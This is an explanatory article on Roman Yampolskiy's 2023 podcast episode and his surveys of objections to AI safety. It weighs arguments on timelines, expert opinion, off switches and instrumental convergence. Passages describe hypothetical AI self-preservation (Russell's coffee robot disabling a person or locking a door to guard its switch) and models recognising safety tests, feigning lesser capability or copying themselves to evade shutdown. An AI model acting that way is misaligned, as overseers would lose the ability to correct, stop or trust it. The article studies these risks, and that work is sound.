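# Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety: The 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast Episode

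## What was the 2023 episode, and which objections does it draw on?

*Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023) is a podcast episode in which the host, Gus Docker, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discuss common objections to taking AI safety seriously. AI safety is the field of research on how to keep AI systems from doing harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, released the episode on 26 May 2023. It runs for 1 hour and 42 minutes.

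In March 2023 the institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May, four days after the episode, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the dispute concerns systems more capable than any that existed at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly all those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster that humanity recovered from would not count, however many people it killed.

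The institute divided the recording into nine chapters. The longest, "Objections to AI safety", fills the first fifteen minutes. It is followed by "Will robots make AI risks salient?", "Was early AI safety research useful?" and "Impossibility results for AI", which starts at about the 37th minute. An impossibility result is a proof or argument that nobody can, in general, achieve some kind of prediction, explanation, verification or control of AI. The next three chapters are "How much risk should we accept?", "Exponential or S-curve?", which is about the pace of progress, and "Will AI accidents increase?" The final two, "Will we know who was right about AI?" and "Difference between AI output and AI model", take up about the last 18 minutes.

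Neither that listing nor the Future of Life Institute's second page for the episode has a transcript. Several of the titles match objections that Yampolskiy had already answered in print. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, named 35 objections and replied briefly to each. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) greatly enlarged the collection in a 60-page survey with the same main title. The chapter on early safety research resembles the objection that nobody can do useful safety work before a superintelligence exists to experiment on. "How much risk should we accept?" resembles one that Yampolskiy labelled "Let's Gamble". The S-curve, growth that climbs steeply and then levels off, appears in the survey among the reasons people give for expecting AI progress to slow.

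### From poker bots to superintelligence

Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville, where he founded the Cybersecurity Lab. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (2018), he told the interviewer Lucas Perry how he came to work on AI safety. His doctoral work was on behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by how they act, and he applied it to software. Online poker rooms were full of bots at the time, and he ran a few himself. He looked for ways to detect bots automatically, then wondered whether such defences could keep up as the bots became more capable, which led him to AGI and superintelligence.

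His security background explains a good deal about the standard he sets. He told Perry that a system was never safe if someone else can disable its safety mechanism, and that merging two safe systems can create a back door. A proof that people can control advanced AI would have to cover every domain and still hold if the system changed itself, learned more, or was deliberately sabotaged. In 2018 he still treated it as an open question whether the problem had a solution. By his second conversation with Perry, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he had written papers arguing for each of the limits in that title.

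### Skeptics, deniers and AI safety skeptics

Yampolskiy took his vocabulary from the dispute over climate change. He adapts a standard description of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. A denier rejects any concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. He uses the milder word "skeptic" for people who doubt that superintelligence would be dangerous, that the damage would be severe, or that the danger deserves resources now. He considers their doubt more defensible than doubt about harms that people can already observe, because nobody can test the safety of a machine that does not exist.

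He also introduced the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe, in theory or at least in practice. Such a person may be more alarmed than the average safety researcher. Yampolskiy himself has come to fit the description. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that people would not be able to control a superintelligence and called for a permanent ban on building one. Yet his 2021 list includes "AI Can't be Safe" as an objection to doing safety work, and he cites his own papers on containing and verifying AI among the grounds for it.

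These labels are less neutral than they look. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of a skeptic from his own earlier paper, and the consensus in that definition is that of the AI safety community, which people join largely because they are already worried. An AI risk skeptic may therefore disagree mainly with the AI researchers who chose to study the risk, whereas a climate skeptic disagrees with climate scientists in general.

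The line between skeptics and deniers also differs between the two papers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe denialists as people who dismiss the dangers altogether, and skeptics as people who accept some danger but question its extent and want more research. They praise the skeptics' view as the better informed of the two. In their conclusions, though, they urge readers to call out "instances of AI risk skepticism", which includes the view they praised earlier. The appeal in the 2021 paper was to call out denialism.

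### The 2021 taxonomy

Yampolskiy sorted the objections into six classes, and believed his to be the first taxonomy made specifically for AI risk.

| Class | Named objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | "Too Far": superintelligence is so distant that working on its risks now wastes effort |
| Technical | 13 | "We can Always just Turn it Off": people can unplug an AI that misbehaves |
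| AI safety | 5 | "AI Safety Can't be Done Today": researchers need a superintelligence to experiment on |
| Ethical | 4 | "Let the Smarter Beings Win": it would be good if more advanced minds replaced humanity |
| Biased | 6 | "Keep it Quiet": talk of danger could cost the field its funding and invite regulation |
| Miscellaneous | 2, plus "Other Arguments" | "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems": governments will step in |

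Under "Other Arguments", Yampolskiy names several objections that he considers too weak to describe, repeats five remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had collected as instantly regrettable, and sets aside 25 more for possible future work. Some of those 25 look at least as serious as the ones he answers, including the claims that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could be "smarter than humans" and that nobody can control research or ban AI.

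Yampolskiy built on four earlier lists. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence answered objections to the idea that machines could think, and three of them return in the taxonomy: that machines lack consciousness, that they cannot originate anything (a point Ada Lovelace made in the nineteenth century), and that the consequences would be too dreadful to contemplate. Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines, so his list mostly leaves aside whether they would be dangerous. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguished intellectual skepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised skepticism, which has other motives. Russell had listed both objections and overly simple remedies, such as putting the AI in a box. The fourth list comes from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, who argued against the whole idea of superintelligence as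 a threat. Labels such as the argument from Emus and the argument from Slavic Pessimism come from that talk, and Yampolskiy leaves it to others to answer those arguments.

The list of 35 objections contains fewer than 35 independent arguments. Yampolskiy notes that "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" resembles "Too Far", and that reprogramming a misbehaving AI amounts to shutting it off. The classification also mixes subject matter (priorities, technical, safety and ethical objections) with a judgement on the people who object ("biased"). The "biased" class includes the worry that safety work slows a project down and lets careless rivals win, which could be true whoever raises it. Yampolskiy explains the worry, compares the situation to software firms skimping on security to reach the market first, and offers no rebuttal.

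### The 2023 survey

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy kept many of the 2021 replies almost word for word but dropped the six classes. They sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under nine headings and a group for the rest. The right-hand column below shows where they placed some of the 2021 entries.

| Category in the survey | The mistake it alleges | A 2021 objection that falls there |
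|---|---|---|
| Crux of Time Illusion | Treating a distant danger as no danger | Too Far |
| We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry | Taking ignorance as a reason for calm | No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI |
| Something Else Takes Priority | Assuming that society must choose between problems | Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety |
| "Something" Is Impossible Illusion | Ruling out future abilities | Superintelligence is Impossible |
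| We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI | Seeing AI as a mere tool and people as the only threat | AI Can't be Conscious |
| Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith | Doing nothing, out of despair or optimism | So Easy it will be Solved Automatically |
| "Negative Anthropocentricism" | Believing that a machine needs human qualities to be dangerous | AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us |
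| Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias | Letting only certain people judge the risk | AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders |
| Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future | Expecting AI to follow the pattern of older technologies | AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems |
| Miscellaneous | Various | Keep it Quiet |

The authors coined "negative anthropocentricism" for the belief that only humans have certain traits and that a machine without them therefore poses no threat. Ordinary anthropocentric thinking, by contrast, projects human traits onto other things. The negative version is the most useful idea in the regrouping because it connects three objections that the 2021 list had left apart: that AI has no body, that it has no drive to preserve itself, and that anything so clever would have common sense. All three assume that a dangerous mind must be like a human one.

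Other boundaries between categories are loose. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy bring up "just turn it off" as an example of false confidence in human control, then answer it in the next category, among the assumptions of faith. They also draw on a much wider range of people than the word "skeptic" suggests. One of the people they answer most often is Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of things going well by default at about 90 per cent, which still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of things going badly.

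### What the lists can settle

The survey sorts objections by the mistake behind them, which presupposes that there is a mistake. It has no category for an objection that is sound, partly sound, or sound only for the next ten years. It does concede that current methods may not lead to AGI, and that there is merit in the point that human values are imperfect. But it turns each concession into a further reason for safety research, so no objection, however good, counts against the case for worry.

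The 2021 paper has a similar gap in its account of skeptics, which leaves out people who have read the best work, understood it and still disagree. Before discussing any argument, Yampolskiy describes who the skeptics are: people without expertise, experts in the wrong branch of AI, professional doubters, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the case, and people with money, careers or self-esteem at stake. The point about interests is fair, and he supports it with the record of tobacco and oil companies. He also calls skeptics smart and ethical, and credits earlier doubters with correcting the over-optimism of early AI research. But he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to stay unconvinced.

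Yampolskiy discounts the views of AI researchers who have not specialised in safety, which is hard to reconcile with the survey. There, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat it as an error to say that only those who build AI may judge its risks, but a few paragraphs later they accuse computer scientists who comment on safety of trespassing outside their field. Their statements about motives are also hard to reconcile. They promise in their introduction to reveal, implicitly, the critics' motivations, and later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda.

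Many of Yampolskiy's replies are only a sentence or two long. He answers "Let's Gamble" by saying that gambling with the future of civilisation does not seem a good proposition, which restates the disagreement. Under "Skepticism of Particular Safety Methods", he considers only companies that disparage their competitors' techniques, and says that such motivated skepticism "should be dismissed". He does not address engineers who have technical reasons to doubt a method. He acknowledges that he did not rebut every type of objection in depth, and that he left out most of the evidence for AI risk because his subject was the skepticism.

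His replies are also brief because he puts the burden of proof on developers. He thinks they must show that their AI is safe whatever it learns and wherever people use it, a standard he admits nobody could meet even for a pit bull. His replies therefore only have to show that some danger remains, not that it is likely, and they rarely estimate how likely it is. Anyone who thinks that people calling for costly precautions must also make a case for them will find many of these replies incomplete.

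Yampolskiy also declares his interest, writing in his acknowledgements that he would gain as a safety researcher if the field flourished, and as a human being from not being exterminated. To remedy bias on both sides, he suggests juries of scientists from unrelated fields, whose only job would be to weigh the evidence for a particular claim, though in both papers the authors judge the evidence themselves.

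## Is it too early to worry, and do most experts think so?

Many people have thought superintelligence is probably centuries away. If they are right, money and talent spent on its dangers today will mostly go to waste, because researchers cannot know what kind of machine they are protecting people from. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, who thinks the future is too uncertain for such concerns to mean much and prefers immediate, clearly defined problems.

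Yampolskiy replies that safety may take longer to work out than AGI takes to build, and that AGI could arrive earlier than people expect. If safety research takes 30 years, it can wait 170 years if AGI is 200 years away, but it is already ten years late if AGI is 20 years away. Since nobody knows how long the research will take, starting early is a reasonable hedge. In his conclusions, however, Yampolskiy calls the time to human-level AI irrelevant because making such a system safe will always take longer than building it. He gives no argument for "always", and if the claim only holds sometimes, the date matters a great deal.

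*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A narrower milestone may come much sooner. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, published in the informal *Notes* of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, forecasts 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The two forecasts are compatible, since an AI could do nearly all AI research and still be worse than people at other work, such as law. The typical expert view is now far from the "hundreds if not thousands of years" in the objection as Yampolskiy phrased it in 2021, though a skeptic can still argue that two decades is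 a long time.

Rohin Shah, an optimist among safety researchers, makes a better argument for patience. He expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically. People would learn from the small failures, much as researchers began working on fairness once they noticed that algorithms were unfair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast the takeoff from roughly human ability to superintelligence will be, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. They add that even a gradual takeoff might last only ten or twenty years.

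That answer deals with speed, but Shah's argument is about the order in which failures occur. A more direct reply is that small failures only help if people can see them. In another METR note, from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and badly elsewhere, and developers would miss the early failures that Shah is counting on.

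### Exponential or S-curve?

Other skeptics accept that AI has improved quickly but doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Erik Larson, who argues that AGI requires abductive inference, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, and that current ideas in computer science do not lead there. Yampolskiy grants that the methods may not scale, but replies that in that case safety researchers need all the time they can get. He added in 2021 that the best systems did not seem to have hit a limit yet, provided developers could get enough computing power.

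Part of this dispute is about the shape of the progress curve, which the Future of Life Institute gave an eleven-minute chapter in the 2023 episode. Progress that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The matching exponential is K × e^(r(t − m)). The logistic divided by the exponential is 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic has reached. The S-curve is therefore 1 per cent below the exponential when it is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below at 10 per cent.

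Take an ability that scores 1 today and doubles every year, and compare it with a logistic curve that starts out almost identically but has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 113.5 | 11.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 505.9 | 50.6% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 803.8 | 80.4% |

If measurements are only accurate to within 10 per cent, nobody can distinguish the curves until about the seventh year, and by then the difference may not matter. If people score 100 on this scale, the exponential passes them after 6.6 years and the logistic less than two months later. If people score 900, the logistic passes them more than three years after the exponential, and if they score 1,500 it never does. People can therefore agree that progress will level off eventually and still disagree completely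 about the danger, which depends on whether the ceiling lies above human ability. Yampolskiy makes the same point about limits on self-improvement, which offer no protection if they lie above the human level.

In November 2026 OpenAI published data relevant to this question, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

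In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures of 13 models for METR. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A plateau in one method of improving AI is weak evidence that AI as a whole is near its ceiling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A curve fitted to these data in late 2025 would probably have shown a plateau. Headlines had declared scaling dead, and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Yet the models kept improving through reinforcement learning, a later stage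 of training that rewards successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time that reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady growth. The earlier source of progress, which had slowed, then picked up again.

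The steep part of the curve deserves the same caution. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the delayed research and computing power then arrived together. If so, the gain from clearing that backlog would not recur. Mowshowitz also notes that the published figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split up text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

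Broader measures of ability do not show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR's researchers that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), also on LessWrong, looks at each company's best scores on one capability index and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. That looks more like two companies adopting the same technique at different times than like self-reinforcing progress.

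Still, the skeptics who thought that current methods could not improve much further were wrong. OpenAI's models, which are still first trained to predict text, have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The loss data cannot show how far these methods can improve, or whether the pace since February 2026 will last.

### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for calm without assuming that AI progress will slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually slow,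 even when inventions come quickly, which gives society time to adapt.

People often mistake the view of AI as normal technology for a prediction that AI will disappoint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had come to share their view because GPT-5 was a let-down might not have understood it. They describe a gap between AI's ability and its usefulness, and some evidence supports this. In March 2026, METR researchers found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test.

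Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he made the case for AI as a normal technology to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

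His condition is now the point of disagreement with Yampolskiy. Hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether the condition still holds. Slow adoption is in any case a better argument about jobs and economic growth than about accidents, because a dangerous system can do damage without being widely used.

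### Present harms and other priorities

Even someone who expects AGI soon might put other problems first, because climate change, pandemics, injustice, biased algorithms and job losses from automation hurt people now. Yampolskiy replies that safe superintelligence could help counter all the other threats to humanity, so money spent on AI safety indirectly addresses them too. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before the severe effects of climate change.

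Yampolskiy's first reply works only if people can make a superintelligence safe, and he no longer believes they can. He could still argue that preventing a catastrophe comes before everything else, but he can no longer present a cure for climate change as a benefit of safety research.

In 2021, Yampolskiy described the narrower objection that the harms of today's AI should take priority over those of AGI, but he did not reply to it. He and Ambartsoumean later answered that society does not have to choose, because some technical problems matter for both present and future systems. This is true of some research, but a legislature with time for one AI bill a year still has to choose.

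In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this complaint from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews, and call it the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from real harms. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms, so the dispute is over the premises.

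Swoboda and colleagues, whose final version appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, conclude that the argument lacks empirical support. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that warnings of extinction were the cause, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the worry. More investment could also fund work on present harms. Many executives signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and others with no such stake.

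Their verdict is fair to the argument as they reconstruct it. A simpler version drops the four effects and assumes only that public attention is limited. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, and estimates that this has happened at least once a year since the 2023 open letter. That is one commentator's impression, and nobody has measured whether work on bias or privacy suffered as a result. Even proof of a distraction would not help us judge the size of the existential risk, because people can be distracted by real and imagined dangers alike.

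### What do most experts think?

In 2009 a panel of the main American association for AI research was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin called the probability of such an explosion "exceedingly small", at least in the foreseeable future, and said that most leading researchers agreed. The serious argument behind such statements is that the people who build these systems know their weaknesses best, and that outsiders are easily impressed by a demonstration.

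Survey results are more mixed. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey is three years old, and only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part.

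One of Yampolskiy's three replies to the appeal to expert opinion is that expertise in AI is not expertise in AI safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may know little about where to put a building's emergency exits. The comparison works well for questions about control and misuse. It works against him on timing, because judging how soon anyone can build AGI requires expertise in AI itself.

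His second reply is that facts do not depend on how many people believe them. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, they would all be wrong, and most scientists once rejected continental drift. But his own definition of AI risk denial relies on a scientific consensus, and he cites open letters with thousands of signatures as proof that one exists. He cannot consistently count agreement as evidence against the deniers but dismiss it as irrelevant when it favours the skeptics. Expert opinion is evidence but not proof, whichever side it supports. Continental drift is also a weak example, since people remember it because the majority was wrong and forget the many lone dissenters who were mistaken.

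He is also unclear about what most AI researchers believe. He says that Dubhashi and Lappin misrepresent AI researchers, but in his conclusions he explains that AI safety developed outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical. Both could be true if opinion had since shifted, but he does not say that it did.

Yampolskiy also points to a conflict of interest. He argues that people whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI will struggle to accept that it is dangerous, and that nobody should expect them to support limits on their own work. The behaviour of the leading companies has since complicated this argument, because two men with a great deal to gain from AI have publicly discussed such limits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data partly to propose common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor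 their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and discussed how such limits might work, though he warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru also answer that talk of danger is a diversion by people heavily invested in AI companies. Self-interest can therefore explain why an executive plays the risk either down or up, which makes it a poor guide to how large the risk is. Safety researchers have interests too. They gain funding and standing when people are afraid, as Yampolskiy admits in his own case, and Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers who found the Distraction Argument unconvincing, works for the Future of Life Institute. Having an interest in a claim is a good reason for others to check the evidence, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

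## Could an advanced AI do serious harm, and could people stop it?

Even if AGI arrives within a few years, it might do no great harm, or people might be able to stop it if it did. Most of the technical objections in Yampolskiy's 2021 taxonomy express one of these two hopes. Several of his replies rely on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and a robot that fetches coffee can illustrate both.

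### A robot that fetches coffee

In these arguments, intelligence means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. The robot can be thought of as having two parts, a planner that predicts where each action will lead and a ranking of the possible outcomes. If a delivered cup of coffee is at the top of the ranking, the planner finds a route to the kitchen. The same planner would work just as well if the top outcome were a cup of tea, or coffee poured over the carpet. A better planner makes the robot better at achieving the top outcome but doesn't change the ranking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

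The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is not worried about an AI takeover, holds much the same view. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy observe that he uses orthogonality, usually an argument for worrying about AI, to argue that a brilliant machine need not want to rule anyone.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone switches it off, so plans that keep it running score higher. The same is true of a robot that fetches tea or trades shares, and many such machines would also do better with more money or computing power.

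*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online debate from about 2019 in which Stuart Russell gave a mathematical version of the argument. His robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the reward is 1 and the person has a 5 per cent chance of intervening, the robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the best plan whenever the chance of intervention is above zero, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

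The orthogonality thesis, if true, means that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but it does not make such a goal likely. Instrumental convergence applies to a machine that plans well, knows about its off switch, can keep people from using it, and has a goal that gives it no reason not to. It does not show how often developers will build such machines.

### Tools, off switches and bodies

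One way to avoid the problem is to build tools instead of agents. The AI researcher François Chollet wants users to stay in full control of an algorithm's objectives, as they do with a search engine. Yampolskiy replies that the distinction between tools and agents is fuzzy and that tools will become agents as they gain abilities. He was right about that trend, since companies that used to sell chatbots now also sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But a fuzzy distinction can still be useful in clear cases, such as telling a route planner from a self-driving car.

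Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, makes a better case for tools in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She argues that people with tool AI would share most of an agent's abilities, so agents might never gain a large lead in important work such as science. She compares this to mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head has an advantage when buying groceries, but anyone making a big financial decision can take the time to use a calculator. Developers could choose to build tool AI, but many are choosing agents, which Grace explains by noting that an agent takes over the work of deciding what to do next.

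The technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins argued that a machine copying itself across a network could do great harm but could not kill everyone, because people can always turn off a computer network, "even if painful". Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are malevolent AIs of very low ability, and nobody can simply turn those off. But viruses don't prove that every AI would be hard to remove. They survive because they are small and spread across millions of computers with different owners, while a leading AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware, and whoever runs the data centre can cut the power.

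The 2023 survey has better answers. People must know when to use the switch, but an AI that could predict what would alarm them would avoid doing it or pretend to be less capable than it was. It might also have copied itself elsewhere. Hawkins's word "painful" matters too, because once banks and hospitals depend on a system, their managers will hesitate to shut it down on suspicion alone. An off switch therefore protects people if they notice trouble in time, still control the hardware and are willing to lose the system.

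Yampolskiy dismisses reprogramming as equivalent to shutting off the current AI. He has a point, since a machine with a reason to resist shutdown has a similar reason to resist a change of goal. But developers retrain models all the time, and they will accept an easy correction much sooner than a shutdown. Reprogramming is therefore a safeguard against faults that people catch early.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and not in the algorithm. Yampolskiy answers that an AI without a body could still use internet access to hire people, spend digital currency, take over connected devices or order synthetic DNA. His answer refutes the claim that software cannot hurt anyone, but it falls well short of showing that software could overpower humanity.

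Grace gives reasons to doubt that an advanced AI could do serious harm, at least quickly. She thinks people owe most of their power to the society around them and little to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI with no legal rights, money or trusted position would start at a disadvantage even if it were smarter than any human. Even with John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. But Grace admits that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model, which is more like adding a town of scientists than one more von Neumann.

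### Consciousness and common sense

Some skeptics believe that a machine could be dangerous only if it were conscious or had emotions. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argued that AI doomsday scenarios wrongly give computers human feelings such as aggression. Yampolskiy replies that the risk does not depend on whether the machine experiences anything. The survey quotes a comparison with a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards a warm vehicle without feeling aggressive. The coffee robot doesn't need feelings either, because its reason for pressing the button comes entirely from the arithmetic.

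Another objection is that a machine might be too intelligent to misunderstand its instructions. Pinker mocks the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that knowing what people want is different from doing it. A con artist, for example, knows exactly what the victim wants but doesn't provide it. Their answer is sound against Pinker and follows directly from orthogonality, since a better planner understands people better but still has the same goals.

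It is less effective against Alexander Kruel, another skeptic in the 2021 list. Kruel argues that an AI has to get through research and then the market, and will survive only if it beats rival products at understanding what people mean and doing it. Yampolskiy responds that almost all existing software is of poor quality. That is weak evidence, because a faulty program usually fails, whereas a dangerous AI would have to be very good at something nobody wanted. A stronger objection is that buyers can only select for behaviour they see. They would reward a system that did what people meant whenever they were checking, even if it did something else at other times.

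### LeCun and the missing drives

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist who now runs AMI Labs, has argued for years that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that LeCun dismisses research showing that such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons. Russell's robot example supports Yampolskiy, because the robot protects itself even though nobody programmed it to.

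LeCun, however, had a second line of defence, which Yampolskiy quotes but does not answer. He said in the debate that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well and thought it would only matter if engineers were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to leave out safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes, and gave five reasons for confidence:

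- Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to protect itself.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
- They could add more when unforeseen problems appeared.
- Even a very intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, specialised in neutralising the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

The second reason is easy to test on Russell's robot by subtracting 1 from its reward if it harms a person. Suppose the robot can also lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch.

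| Robot's choice | Reward for coffee only | With a penalty of 1 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Switch off the person | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lock the door | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A simple penalty does stop the robot from attacking anyone, as LeCun says, but the robot then locks the door, which also keeps people from reaching the switch. If the designer adds a penalty for locking doors, the robot may find a third way to protect the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add each one explicitly.

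LeCun's third reason is meant to deal with this, and his example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks when problems surfaced. Russell used the same example for his own argument, because a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Facebook's experience supports both men, since it shows that companies do deploy bad objectives and can also fix them, at least when the system can't resist.

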